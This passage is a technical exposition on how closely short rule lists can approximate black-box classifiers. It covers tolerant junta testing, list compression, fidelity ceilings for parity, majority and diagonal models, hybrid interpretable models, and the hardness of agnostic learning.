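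Such a model can easily fail the test even when an excellent surrogate exists. Suppose a five-rule list matches the model on 99% of uniform inputs, and the exceptions depend on hundreds of other attributes. Each comparison in Bshouty's tester then has roughly a 2% chance of exposing a new block. Getting 980 agreements in a row is practically impossible, so the tester keeps finding blocks until it exceeds its limit and rejects the model.

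Tolerant testing, which Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced in 2006, closes most of this gap. A tolerant tester must accept any model within ε₁ of the property and reject any model more than ε₂ away. This can take many more queries than ordinary testing. *Tolerant Junta Testing and the Connection to Submodular Optimization and Function Isomorphism* (Blais, Canonne and colleagues, 2016) points to properties for which ordinary testers need a sublinear number of queries but tolerant ones need a linear number.

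Much of this work concerns juntas. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k attributes, so every list of five one-attribute rules is a 5-junta. If no 5-junta comes within 10% of the model, no such list does either. But a model can be close to a junta without being close to a list of one-attribute rules. For example, "exactly one of A and B" is a 2-junta, but every list of one-attribute rules gets it wrong on at least a quarter of uniformly distributed inputs.

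For a given set of five attributes, the best predictor assigns each of their 32 patterns the model's most common output for that pattern. To estimate its error, the analyst can draw pairs of random inputs that agree on those five attributes and measure how often the model's outputs differ. If they differ with probability p, the error is at most p and at least (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2. *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026) uses the inequality that gives these limits. If 10% of pairs differ, for example, the best predictor's fidelity is between 90% and 94.7%, and no rule list on those attributes can exceed it.

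The earlier counting argument shows that about 44,500 labelled samples are enough to estimate the error of the best 5-junta to within 2.5 percentage points, but the analyst would have to search all 8.25 × 10^12 sets of five attributes. Theorists look for query counts that don't depend on n. These are the current bounds for uniform inputs.

| Task | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junta testing | O(k log k + k/ε) | Order k log k for constant ε |
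| Tolerant, queries fixed in advance, constant gap | 2^Õ(√k) | 2^Ω(√k) |
| Tolerant, adaptive queries | 2^Õ(k^(1/3)), for a constant gap | k^Ω(log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁))) |

When all queries are fixed in advance, even distinguishing a model within 1% of a k-junta from one more than 20% away takes 2^Ω(√k) queries, as Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing*. Nadimpalli and Patel (2024) give the matching upper bound in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025) give the upper bound for adaptive queries in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, and link the problem to finding the best single "and" condition when none fits exactly.

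*New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (Chen and Patel, 2023) proves the adaptive lower bound by hiding k attributes among a slightly larger number. Suppose there are two extra attributes, so each pattern of values for the k attributes covers four inputs. In one kind of model, every output is a coin flip, and the best predictor that uses only the k attributes is wrong on about 31% of inputs. In the other kind, the outputs also look random, but each pattern has an odd number of "no" outputs. The outputs therefore always split three to one, and the error is 25%. To distinguish the two kinds, a tester has to query all four inputs of some pattern without knowing which attributes are the extra ones. Using more extra attributes makes them harder to guess but also brings the two error rates closer together.

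For a constant gap, this lower bound is only polynomial in k. Tal and Yuan point out that even for ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.49, nobody has found an adaptive tester that clearly beats 2^(k^(1/3)) or proved that a polynomial number of queries is too few. They prove that quantum queries can be far more efficient for some error rates, but using them would require running the model on a quantum computer.

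Chen and Patel cite an algorithm by Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer that achieves a weaker goal with polynomially many queries. It distinguishes models close to a k-junta from models far from every junta on O(k/(ε₂ − ε₁)²) attributes. For k = 5 and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is 2,000 attributes if the constant is 1. The running example has only 1,000 attributes, so every model is a junta within that bound and the test can't rule out any model.

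### Whether to test or fit first

For a short list, it is usually simpler to fit the list and measure its fidelity. The modified baseline procedure tests the model and fits a list within the same 622 queries. If the procedure rejects the model, the analyst can still fit a list to the attributes it found and measure that list's fidelity on fresh inputs. The analyst can't tell from a tester's rejection alone whether the best list has 99% fidelity or 60%.

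Testing first makes sense when the analyst needs to know whether the model exactly matches a rule list. If a vendor claims that a model is a plain list of one-attribute rules, four outputs like those for A, B, C and D can refute the claim. Testing can also help when rules are wide, because fitting then means searching through n² or n³ conditions. For rules that test up to a constant number of attributes, Bshouty's tester still makes only Õ(1/ε) queries on uniform inputs. But if nobody expects an exact match, the analyst will want a fitted list and its fidelity whether the model passes or fails, so the queries are better used for those.

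## The best fidelity a short list can reach when the model is not one

A fitted list can disagree with the model because no list of the allowed length matches it, or because the learner missed the best list. In the earlier loan example, the best five-rule list disagrees with the model on 12% of applicants. If a fitted list disagrees on 17%, more queries or a better search can reduce that by at most five points. The other 12 points are *opt*, which learning theorists also call the approximation error. *Opt* depends only on the model, the inputs, the attributes and the kind of list the analyst allows. For a five-rule list, it can be anywhere from zero to 50%.

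### Cutting a long list short

Some models are rule lists that are too long to read. Shortening them reduces fidelity only slightly on uniform inputs. A list of one-attribute rules never has to test the same attribute twice, so each rule applies to half of the inputs that reach it. Half of all inputs remain after the first rule, a quarter remain after the second, and a share of 2^−j remain after the first j.

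If the analyst replaces everything below rule j with a default, the shortened list can differ from the full one only on inputs that get past rule j, so the two disagree on at most 2^−j of all inputs. To keep this bound within ε/2, the analyst needs at least log₂(2/ε) rules. At ε = 0.05, log₂ 40 is about 5.3, so six rules are enough, and the two lists disagree on at most 1/64 of inputs, or about 1.6%.

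In *Testable Testing*, Chen and colleagues use this cut to learn lists of any length from uniform samples. The learner chooses the short list with the fewest mismatches, and the other half of ε covers fitting error. With 1,000 attributes, choosing among the six-rule lists takes about 4,800 labelled samples, compared with the earlier 146,000 for lists of any length.

Choosing the default carefully halves the maximum loss. The full list gives one of its two outputs for at least half of the inputs that get past rule j, and the analyst can use that output as the default. On uniform inputs, the first four rules with this default disagree with the full list at most 1/32 of the time, or 3.1%. Even a list of 1,000 one-attribute rules then has a four-rule surrogate with at least 96.9% fidelity.

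The argument fails when most rules apply to few inputs. Suppose applicants have 100 equally common occupations, each attribute records whether an applicant has a particular occupation, and the model approves 50 of the occupations. This model is a list of 50 rules ("if nurse, yes; else if electrician, yes", and so on) with a default of no. A five-rule list can single out only five occupations and must treat the other 95 alike. It can reach at most 55% fidelity, for example by approving five of the occupations the model approves and refusing everyone else. Reaching 95% takes 45 rules.

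If each rule applies to a share p of the inputs that reach it, then a share (1 − p)^j of all inputs matches none of the first j rules. Getting that share below 2.5% takes six rules when p = 50% and 183 rules when p = 2%.

### Shortening lists with wider rules

A rule that tests two attributes applies to a quarter of uniform inputs. If no two rules share an attribute, fewer than 2.5% of inputs match none of the first 13 rules. If each rule tests three attributes, it takes 28 rules to get below 2.5%.

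When rules share attributes, the ones at the top are not always the most important. Suppose a list begins with 20 rules of the form "if A and B₁, yes", "if A and B₂, yes" and so on. Together they decide almost every input that has A and no input that lacks it. Cutting the list after rule 20 would leave half of all inputs to the default. A better list omits rules 6 to 20, which decide only 1.6% of inputs, and keeps the rules below them.

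Lovett, Wu and Zhang (2020), in *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions*, proved that selective deletion works for every list on uniform inputs. From any list of width w, an analyst can keep

(2 + (1/w) log(1/ε))^O(w)

rules, delete the rest, and change the output on at most a share ε of inputs. The number of rules depends on neither the number of attributes nor the length of the original list. The rules to keep are the ones that decide the most inputs. Deleting a rule affects only the inputs that it used to decide.

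The proof fixes each attribute at a random value with probability β. Some rules can then no longer be satisfied, and others are never reached because a rule above them always applies. The average number of rules that survive, meaning they can still decide an input, is at most (4/β)^w, however long the list is. For rules of width 2 and β = 1/2, this bound is 64. A rule that decides many inputs is likely to survive, because the share of inputs a rule decides is at most its survival probability raised to the power (1 + β)/(2β), which is greater than 1. Since the survival probabilities sum to at most (4/β)^w, only a few rules can have a high one, and the rest together decide few inputs.

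The guarantee is weak for lists short enough for people to read. For ε = 0.05 and the best choice of β, the formula in the proof gives about 120 rules at width 1, compared with six from the direct argument. At width 2, the formula gives about 11,500 rules.

Lovett and colleagues also show that the general bound is the best possible, apart from the constant in the exponent. Every yes/no function of w attributes can be written as a list of width w, and there are 2^(2^w) such functions, too many for short lists to approximate them all. Some list of width w must therefore disagree on more than a third of inputs with every list of the same width that has at most 2^w/(100w) rules. For width 20, this excludes surrogates of up to 524 rules. For widths below ten, this limit is less than one rule, so the result does not constrain the lists that analysts usually fit.

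### Parity

Most trained models are not rule lists of any length. The hardest case for a short list is a parity model, which outputs yes when an odd number of certain attributes are present.

When the model is a parity and inputs are uniform, any surrogate that ignores at least one of the parity's attributes has a fidelity of exactly 50%. Each input can be paired with the copy that differs only in an ignored attribute. The model gives the two inputs different outputs, but the surrogate gives them the same one, so it is right about exactly one of them. A list of k one-attribute rules tests at most k attributes, so its fidelity is exactly 50% whenever the parity has more than k.

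Longer lists barely help. If the model is a parity of m attributes, at most a fraction 2^−(m−1) of inputs reach the rule that tests the last of those attributes, and the list is right on only half of the remaining inputs. Its fidelity is therefore at most 1/2 + 2^−m, however long it is, which is 53.1% for five attributes.

### Majority

Suppose a model outputs yes when at least 51 of 101 attributes are present. On uniform inputs, the best surrogate that uses only five of the attributes outputs yes when at least three of them are present. The probability that it matches the model depends on how many of the five are present.

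| Split among the five attributes | Share of inputs | Surrogate is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 62.5% | 54.1% |
| 4 to 1 | 31.25% | 62.0% |
| 5 to 0 | 6.25% | 69.5% |

The average is 57.5%. No surrogate that uses five attributes can do better, whether it is a list, a tree or a neural network. If a model's formula is unknown, an analyst can estimate such a ceiling with the paired queries described earlier.

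A list of five one-attribute rules does slightly worse because it can't represent a count. The best such list is "if A, yes; else if not B, no; else if C, yes; else if not D, no; else if E, yes; otherwise, no". Its fidelity is 55.2%, little more than the 54.0% of the single rule "if A, yes; otherwise, no".

On uniform inputs, cutting a longer list of one-attribute rules after the fifth rule lowers its fidelity by at most 1.6 percentage points, so no list of these rules, however long, can exceed 56.8%. Even a surrogate that can combine attributes in any way needs 99 of the 101 attributes to reach 95%.

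### A diagonal boundary

Let x and y be two independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, such as an applicant's percentile ranks for income and savings. The model outputs yes when x + y is at least 1. Each rule may compare one of the numbers with a threshold. The best five-rule list moves along the diagonal in steps:

1. If x ≥ 5/6, output yes.
2. Else if y < 1/3, output no.
3. Else if x ≥ 1/2, output yes.
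4. Else if y < 2/3, output no.
5. Else if x ≥ 1/6, output yes.

Otherwise, output no.

Each rule cuts a strip off the rectangle that is left, so k rules divide the unit square into k + 1 rectangles with one output each. If the diagonal crosses a rectangle over a width of l, the rectangle contains a triangle of area at least l²/2 on each side of the line, and its output is wrong on one side. The widths add up to 1. The total error is smallest when they are all equal, which gives

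(k + 1) × 1/(2(k + 1)²) = 1/(2(k + 1)).

The alternating list achieves this minimum. Its fidelity is 91.7% with five rules, 95% with nine and 99% with 49. A decision tree with k + 1 leaves also divides the square into k + 1 rectangles, so it can't do better. If thresholds must be multiples of 0.05, the fidelity of the best five-rule list drops to 91.5%.

The best fidelity also depends on how the inputs are distributed. If each applicant's income rank equals their savings rank, the single rule "if x ≥ 1/2, yes" matches the model exactly. If all applicants lie in a narrow band spread evenly around the model's diagonal boundary, the best fidelity a list of fixed length can reach approaches 50% as the band narrows.

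*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies this dependence for decision trees built from simple tests. It covers how deep the trees must be, but not how to find them. It proves that for any model and any sufficiently simple class of tests, exactly one of three cases holds. Variants of the diagonal model illustrate all three.

- Under some input distribution, no tree comes arbitrarily close to the model. This happens if the tests may use x but not y, because every applicant could have x = 1/2.
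- Trees can come arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no formula based on the target accuracy limits the depth they need. This is the case for the diagonal with thresholds on both numbers.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy. This happens if no applicant can have a total from 0.9 up to 1. A list of 18 rules with thresholds at multiples of 0.1 then matches the model everywhere.

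There is no intermediate case in which the depth has to grow slowly as the target accuracy rises. The theory gives little practical help for yes/no attributes, because a tree that tests all 1,000 attributes in the running example matches any model. Every model therefore belongs to the third case, with a fixed depth that may be as large as 1,000.

### Shared influence matters more than size

A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well a short list can match it. No short list closely approximates the parity or majority model, even though each can be described in one sentence. A network with millions of weights can learn a function that a five-rule list reproduces exactly.

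The number of attributes that share influence over the output is a better guide to the fidelity a short list can reach. The loan list and the majority vote are both halfspaces, but in the loan list the first rule that applies outweighs everything below it, while in the majority vote all 101 attributes have equal weight. A list that tests five of those 101 attributes uses only about a twentieth of the evidence.

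One measure of shared influence is total influence, the average number of attributes that would each change the output if flipped alone. On uniform inputs, it is below 2 for any list of one-attribute rules, about 8 for the majority of 101 attributes, and 101 for their parity. In the running example, a total influence of 8 means that 0.8% of single flips change the output. An analyst can estimate this percentage by flipping random attributes of random inputs.

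Lovett and colleagues cite Friedgut's theorem that a model with total influence I is ε-close to a function of 2^O(I/ε) attributes. A model with low total influence can therefore be approximated using a limited number of attributes, although the limit can be very large. But a short list may still fit it poorly. For example, the model "exactly one of A and B" has a total influence of 2, and the best list of one-attribute rules has only 75% fidelity.

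### The constant answer as a baseline

In the parity, majority and diagonal examples, the model outputs yes on half of the inputs, so a constant answer has 50% fidelity. Many real models are less balanced, so "always no" can meet a 95% target, as it did for the hidden-pattern model.

Even a list that looks informative may have no higher fidelity than a constant answer. Suppose inputs are uniform and a model refuses everyone who lacks any of four attributes. It decides the remaining sixteenth by the parity of 20 other attributes, so it approves one input in 32. "Always no" has 96.9% fidelity, which exceeds the target in the running example. No five-rule list does better, because any surrogate that ignores one of the 20 attributes matches the model on exactly half of that sixteenth.

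An analyst should therefore compare a list's fidelity F with the fidelity B of the better constant answer. The share of the constant answer's errors that the list removes is

(F − B)/(1 − B).

Compared with always answering "no", a list with 95% fidelity makes 90% fewer errors if the model approves half of all inputs, but only 50% fewer if the model approves a tenth. For the model that approves one input in 32, the list makes more errors than "always no", which has about 97% fidelity.

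### What an analyst can trade for fidelity

When the best short list isn't good enough, the analyst can allow more or wider rules, choose better attributes, or use the list on only some of the inputs. How much each change helps depends on the model.

| Surrogate | Parity of 20 attributes | Majority of 101 attributes | x + y ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five one-attribute rules | 50% | 55.2% | 91.7% |
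| More one-attribute rules | 50.0001% at most | 56.8% at most | 95% with nine rules |
| Five rules of width 2 | 50% | below 60% | at least 95.5% |
| Rules that test a count or sum | 100% with 20 rules | 100% with one rule | 100% with one rule |
| Five one-attribute rules, with the rest left to the model | no gain | almost no gain | 95% on 83% of inputs |

Adding rules helps when each new rule determines the output for a sizeable share of the inputs, as in the diagonal and occupation examples. Wider rules help when a few attributes interact. For "exactly one of A and B", two rules of width 2 raise the fidelity from 75% to 100%. Both changes require more labelled samples and make the list harder to read.

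Better attributes can have a much larger effect, and they require few extra samples. A single rule that tests how many of the 101 attributes are present reproduces the majority vote. Counting rules can also compute the parity of 20 attributes with a list of 20 rules, which starts with "if all 20 are present, no; else if at least 19 are present, yes" and continues down to one. For a parity of 101 attributes, the best five counting rules reach about 69%, compared with 50% for five one-attribute rules.

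Chattopadhyay, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Lower bounds for linear decision lists*, show that lists remain limited even when every rule can test a weighted sum with any weights. Their example is a model that compares two sets of n yes/no answers and outputs yes when the sets differ on more than half of the answers. Any such list that matches this model exactly needs at least 2^(0.18n) rules when n is large. For n = 100, this formula gives about 260,000 rules.

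The proof arranges all possible inputs in a grid, where the first set of answers determines the row and the second determines the column. Any list of k weighted-sum rules gives a single output throughout some block containing at least 1/k of the rows and 1/k of the columns. The comparison model gives a single output only on tiny blocks, so a list that matches it exactly needs a very large k. This bound doesn't rule out high fidelity with fewer rules.

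One rule is enough if the list can use an attribute for the number of answers that differ. But someone has to think of that attribute, and querying the model won't reveal it. Some attributes also raise fidelity without being useful. An analyst could add the model's own score as an attribute and reach 100% fidelity with one rule, but the list wouldn't explain how the model arrives at that score.

Changing the format can also help. Vidal and Ferry describe decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that separate branches can merge again. For a parity of 20 attributes, a diagram only has to record whether the number of true attributes so far is odd or even, so it needs 39 tests, while a tree needs about a million leaves.

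### Leaving some inputs to the model

The last option is to use readable rules for some inputs and run the original model on the rest. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define such a hybrid as a simple model, a complex model and the region where the simple model decides. They call the share of inputs in that region the transparency, which is 100% for a stand-alone rule list and zero for a black box.

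A rule list becomes a hybrid if its default is "run the model" instead of yes or no. In the diagonal example, five rules with adjusted thresholds can decide 83% of inputs with 95% fidelity on those inputs, while covering every input at 95% takes nine rules. A hybrid is also a better surrogate for the model that approves one input in 32. Four rules refuse everyone who lacks any of the four required attributes. They decide 93.75% of inputs with no errors and leave the rest to the model. "Always no" also has high fidelity, but it doesn't show where the approvals are.

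For the majority vote, a hybrid is almost useless, because a rule that predicts the output with 95% confidence has to test at least 16 attributes and so covers at most one input in 65,536. For parity, no rule predicts the output better than a coin flip unless it tests every attribute.

Earlier work built hybrids around models trained in advance. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) uses one set of rules to predict yes and another to predict no, and sends any input that no rule covers to the black box. The training objective combines accuracy, simplicity and transparency. If the penalty for complexity is high enough, the method drops every rule and sends every input to the black box. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) applies the same idea to rules and linear models.

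According to Ferry and colleagues, these earlier methods rely on randomized local search, which makes it hard to consistently reach a chosen level of transparency. Their method, HybridCORELS, extends the CORELS search for optimal rule lists. The analyst sets a minimum transparency, and the search returns rules that are provably optimal under that constraint. One version starts from a trained black box, as a surrogate learner must. The other learns the rules first and then trains a black box that specializes in the remaining inputs.

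They also derive an error bound that is tightest at an intermediate level of transparency, because using a simple model in part of the input space reduces the number of possible hybrids and so lowers the risk of overfitting. They warn that the bound is too loose to identify the best level in practice. The bound also applies to accuracy on true labels rather than fidelity to a fixed model. A hybrid never disagrees with the fixed model on inputs it leaves to that model, so it can reach 100% overall fidelity by deciding nothing itself. An analyst should therefore report both the transparency and the fidelity of the rules on the inputs they decide.

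## Searching for the best list when none fits exactly

For the majority vote and the diagonal boundary, the model's formula was known, so a short calculation was enough to find the best five-rule list. For a trained model, the analyst has only the outputs to work from, and the goal is a list that disagrees with the model at a rate of at most *opt* + ε. In the running example, about 37,000 labelled samples are enough, so the hard part is the computing time.

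Rivest's greedy algorithm fails when no list fits exactly, because it looks for a test where every sample that passes has the same output. Suppose a five-rule list agrees with the model on 99% of uniform inputs and the exceptions are scattered. The condition of its first rule holds for about 18,500 of the 37,000 samples, and about 185 of those are exceptions. Every test has mismatches like these, so the algorithm stops before writing any rules. An analyst can allow a few mismatches per rule, but later rules can't correct the mistakes of a poor first rule.

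### A worst case where almost nothing can be found

A monomial, or conjunction, is an "and" of attributes or their opposites, such as "A and not B and C". In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2009) proved that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with more than 1/2 + ε of a set of labelled examples, even when some conjunction agrees with 1 − ε of them. With ε = 0.01, this means that even if a conjunction matches 99% of the examples, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that matches more than 51%, unless P = NP, although always giving the more common label matches at least 50%.

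The theorem covers rule lists of width 1 because they lie between conjunctions and halfspaces:

1. Every conjunction is a rule list. "A and not B and C" becomes "if not A, no; else if B, no; else if not C, no; otherwise yes". If a conjunction matches 99% of the examples, the best rule list matches at least 99%.
2. A learner that always came within one percentage point of the best list would therefore return a list that matches at least 98%.
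3. Every rule list of width 1 is a halfspace, so the learner would have found a halfspace far above 51%, which is NP-hard.

The theorem concerns a given set of examples, but the earlier sampling bounds carry it over to distributions.

The proof starts from a puzzle called Label Cover. Each vertex of a network needs a label, and the labels within each group of connected vertices must be compatible. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some labelling satisfies nearly every group from puzzles where every labelling fails nearly all of them. Feldman and colleagues create one attribute for each vertex-label pair, so a labelling corresponds to an "or" of one attribute per vertex. (Reversing the attributes and the outputs turns the "or" into an "and".) Each example involves the vertices of only one group. If some labelling satisfies nearly every group, its "or" matches nearly all the examples.

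The yes and no examples are built to have the same averages for every combination of up to four attributes, so a halfspace that spreads its weight thinly over many attributes can't distinguish them. A halfspace that does better than guessing must therefore put large weights on a few attributes, which can be used to find labels that satisfy a fair share of the groups. A fast method for finding such halfspaces would solve the puzzle.

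### Short lists, ordinary data and 1,000 attributes

The conjunction hidden in these examples tests one attribute per vertex, so it gets longer as the puzzle grows. The theorem doesn't apply to lists of at most five rules, because exhaustive search over those takes polynomial time. The hard examples also have no good list that tests at most four attributes. Any four attributes look the same in the yes and no examples, so every such list is right about half the time.

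The exceptions in the hard examples are also placed where they hinder a learner most. Feldman and colleagues note that known algorithms could learn conjunctions, rule lists and halfspaces in polynomial time if exceptions were random, with each output flipped independently at the same rate. A surrogate's exceptions are the inputs on which the model follows logic that the list lacks, so they aren't random. But nobody chose them to mislead a learner, so real problems probably lie between these two extremes.

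NP-hardness describes how the difficulty grows with n, so it gives little information about n = 1,000 in particular. For conjunctions, Feldman and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kalai and co-authors that takes time 2^Õ(√n) under any distribution. At n = 1,000, this is about 3 billion steps if the hidden factor in the exponent is 1, and about 10^95 if it is log₂ n. Allowing an unreadable output doesn't make the general problem easy either, because a polynomial-time agnostic learner for conjunctions, with any form of output, would also learn "or"s of conjunctions, which is a major open problem.

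### When chosen queries stop helping

When some list fits exactly, a learner that chooses its queries can find the relevant attributes under any distribution. In 1994, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured that queries would not help in agnostic learning. Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved this for learners that must work under every distribution.

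The proof is short. Suppose a fast learner uses queries and always comes within ε of the best list. Someone who has only labelled samples can run it anyway:

1. Draw a large sample, and treat it as the whole input distribution.
2. When the learner queries an input in the sample, give the recorded output.
3. When it queries any other input, make up an answer, such as "no".

Inputs outside the sample have probability zero under this distribution, so the made-up answers don't change which list fits best. The learner's guarantee still holds, so the learner returns a list that is close to the best on the sample and therefore on the original distribution. The made-up answers contained no information, so the learner didn't need them.

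Together with the hardness theorem, this means that a fast query learner for rule lists under every distribution would give fast randomized algorithms for NP-hard problems. A guarantee that covers every distribution can't depend on a real model's answers, although those answers are not made up and may well help an analyst.

If the distribution is fixed in advance, queries can make a large difference. Feldman constructed a class of functions that a learner can learn agnostically on uniform inputs in polynomial time with queries but not with random examples alone, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For parities, a more familiar class, an algorithm published by Goldreich and Levin in 1989 uses queries to find the best match to a model on uniform inputs in polynomial time. The best known method using only random examples takes time 2^O(n/log n), or about 10^30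 steps at n = 1,000 with the constant set to 1.

### Boosting parities into a predictor

*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (Feldman, 2009) uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to build a predictor that comes within ε of the best rule list on uniform inputs. The model's output f(x) is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Feldman's algorithm keeps a score h(x) between −1 and 1 for every input x.

1. Start with a score of 0 everywhere.
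2. Give each input a random new label whose average is (f(x) − h(x))/2. Where the score already equals the model's output, the new label is a coin toss. Where the score is the exact opposite, the new label is the model's output.
3. Find a parity, or the opposite of one, that matches the new labels better than chance. Add a small multiple of it to the score, and cut off any values beyond −1 or 1.
4. Check whether the reverse of the current prediction matches the new labels better than chance. If it does, add a small multiple of that to the score. This corrects scores that have become too extreme.
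5. When neither step helps any more, stop. Predict yes where the score is positive.

Ordinary boosting changes how often each input appears, but Goldreich and Levin's algorithm needs a uniform distribution. Changing only the labels keeps the distribution uniform.

A suitable parity exists as long as some short list still matches the new labels noticeably better than chance. A list of five one-attribute rules is a tree with six leaves, and any such tree equals a weighted sum of parities in which the absolute values of the weights sum to at most six. At least one parity therefore has at least a sixth of the list's advantage over guessing. Each added parity brings the score closer to the model by at least a fixed amount, which limits how many can be added. For five rules and ε = 0.05, the bound in the proof is about 173,000 parities.

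Nobody can read a vote of that size as a rule list, and it can match the model much better than any list does. For example, if the model is a parity of 20 attributes, boosting can approximate it closely, while the best five-rule list is right half the time. The boosted predictor's high fidelity is therefore not evidence that a good list exists.

Low fidelity is more informative. The predictor's disagreement with the black box is at most *opt* + ε, so if it reaches only 80% fidelity with ε = 0.05, no five-rule list can exceed 85% on uniform inputs, and an analyst could stop looking for one that does.

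### Learners that return a readable tree

A learner is called proper if its output has the same form as the models it competes with. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, gave a proper agnostic learner for decision trees on uniform inputs. It uses queries and returns a tree with at most s leaves, whose disagreement is within ε of the best tree of that size. Its running time is

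Õ(n²) · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)).

Earlier proper algorithms took about n^log n time for trees of size polynomial in n, even when a tree fitted the model exactly.

Standard tree-growing programs split the root on the attribute that looks best, then do the same in each branch. An earlier algorithm formalized this by always choosing the attribute with the most influence, meaning the one whose change, with all others fixed, most often changes the output. For some models that are themselves trees with s leaves, this greedy tree needs roughly s^log s leaves to do much better than guessing. Blanc and colleagues instead try every attribute whose influence is above a threshold and use dynamic programming to find the best subtree below each one.

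A pruning lemma lets the search ignore low-influence attributes. The best tree may test some attributes whose influence on the inputs that reach the test is below a threshold. Replacing each of these tests with the better of its two subtrees lowers fidelity by a total of at most the threshold times the average number of tests per input.

The lemma also applies to rule lists. Pruning a list either deletes a rule or ends the list at that point, so the result is still a list. On uniform inputs, a list of one-attribute rules applies fewer than two tests on average. Suppose an analyst removes every rule whose attribute, when flipped alone, changes the model's output on less than 2.5% of the inputs that reach the rule. By the lemma, the total loss is then less than 2.5 percentage points.

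If the model is exactly a rule list, its total influence is below 2, so at most 80 attributes can pass this threshold at the first rule. If the model is only close to a list, hundreds may pass. Blanc and colleagues handle this by smoothing the model, replacing its output on each input with the average output on slightly randomized copies of that input. Smoothing limits the number of influential attributes regardless of n. For five-rule lists and ε = 0.05, though, the limit is about 3,200, so it excludes nothing when n is 1,000 and helps only when n is much larger.

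The full algorithm doesn't save much at this size either, though it does with larger trees. With six leaves and the constant in the exponent set to 1, it takes about 7 × 10^17 steps, not far below the 2 × 10^18 candidate lists.

*Open Problem* (2022) asks for an algorithm with queries whose running time is polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. Doing this from random examples alone would be harder. Every function of k attributes is a tree with at most 2^k leaves, so a polynomial-time algorithm that used only random examples could also find log n relevant attributes among n, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. For monotone models, however, Blanc and colleagues' algorithm can estimate an attribute's influence from random examples, because the influence is the difference between the yes-rate of inputs that have the attribute and the yes-rate of inputs that lack it.

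### Searching every short list

For one-attribute rules on uniform inputs, the earlier proper method is much simpler. Among all lists of log₂(2/ε) rules, it keeps the one with the fewest mismatches. Given enough samples, this list's error is within ε of that of the best list of any length, even when none fits exactly. The method runs in n^O(log(1/ε)) time, which is polynomial for a fixed ε, and needs no chosen queries.

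At ε = 0.05, this means six rules. With 1,000 attributes, there are about 8 × 10^21 such lists, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 260,000 years. With the better default, five rules are enough, and the time drops back to 65 years. About 147,000 labelled samples keep the sampling error within 2.5 points.

As in the exact-fit case, trying sets of five attributes is faster than trying whole lists. For each set, the learner counts the yes and no outputs for each of the 32 patterns and calculates the best list from the counts. At any point in a list, each of the five attributes is known to be present, known to be absent or still untested, which gives 3^5 = 243 groups of inputs. Starting with the smallest groups, the learner finds the best list for each. That list either gives the whole group one output or tests an attribute to split the group in half. If it splits the group,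 it gives one half the more common output in that half and uses the best list already found for the other.

This calculation is exact for any sample. Only the argument for cutting long lists depends on uniform inputs. But there are still 8.25 × 10^12 sets to try, and each now requires counting 37,000 samples instead of 904.

### Learners that check their own assumptions

The guarantees for boosting and proper tree learning assume uniform inputs, but real applicants are not uniformly distributed. Karchmer (2023), in *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings*, relaxed this assumption by allowing the attributes to fall into a few independent blocks, with arbitrary and unknown dependencies inside each block. The algorithms cover a broad class of circuits, but with two blocks they take about 2^(n/2) time, or 2^500 in the running example. Karchmer points out that, by Feldman's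 theorem, extending them to arbitrary distributions would remove the need for queries.

Testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced, lets the learner abstain, as the testers described earlier can, unless the inputs really are uniform. Any surrogate the learner returns must be within ε of the best one on the actual inputs. An analyst can easily measure a fitted list's fidelity on real inputs, but it is much harder to show that no other list would do better there.

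Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, proved that queries cannot make this task much faster than ordinary agnostic learning from uniform random samples. Their proof considers samples whose labels are either coin tosses or the outputs of some function in the class, and uses a testable learner to find out which:

1. Invent a random model that answers every query with a coin toss.
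2. Pass on only the samples whose labels agree with the invented model.
3. Run the testable learner on them, and see whether it abstains or how well its output fits.

If the labels are coin tosses, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner has to return an output, which is right only about half the time. If the labels come from a function in the class, the learner either abstains or returns an accurate output. Its behavior therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though every query was answered with a coin toss. An earlier theorem turns a method for telling these two kinds of labels apart into a learner that uses only random samples.

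A rule list of width w can compute the parity of any w attributes. If learning such parities from noisy random samples is as hard as researchers believe, a testable learner for lists of width w needs time that grows like n^w, with or without queries. This bound matters little at width 1, where exhaustive search already works from random samples. Lange and Qiao also show that algorithms that use queries only to estimate averages, such as the tree learner of Blanc and colleagues, can't be made testable without losing their speed.

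Queries can still help the learner return a readable tree. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) combines the tree learner with a test of the real inputs. The learner queries the model on uniform inputs and fits a near-best tree. It then checks whether any small tree would disagree with the model at a noticeably different rate on real inputs than on uniform ones. If none would, the fitted tree is also near-best on real inputs. Otherwise, the learner may abstain. Previous testable learners for trees had similar running times but returned polynomials instead of trees.

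The running time is (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)). In the running example, this is about 10^30 steps for six leaves if the constant in the exponent is set to 1. Bun and colleagues also give a version that needs no queries, but its disagreement can be as high as 3 · *opt* + ε. If the best tree disagrees with the loan model on 12% of applicants and ε is 5%, the disagreement can reach 41%, which is little better than guessing.

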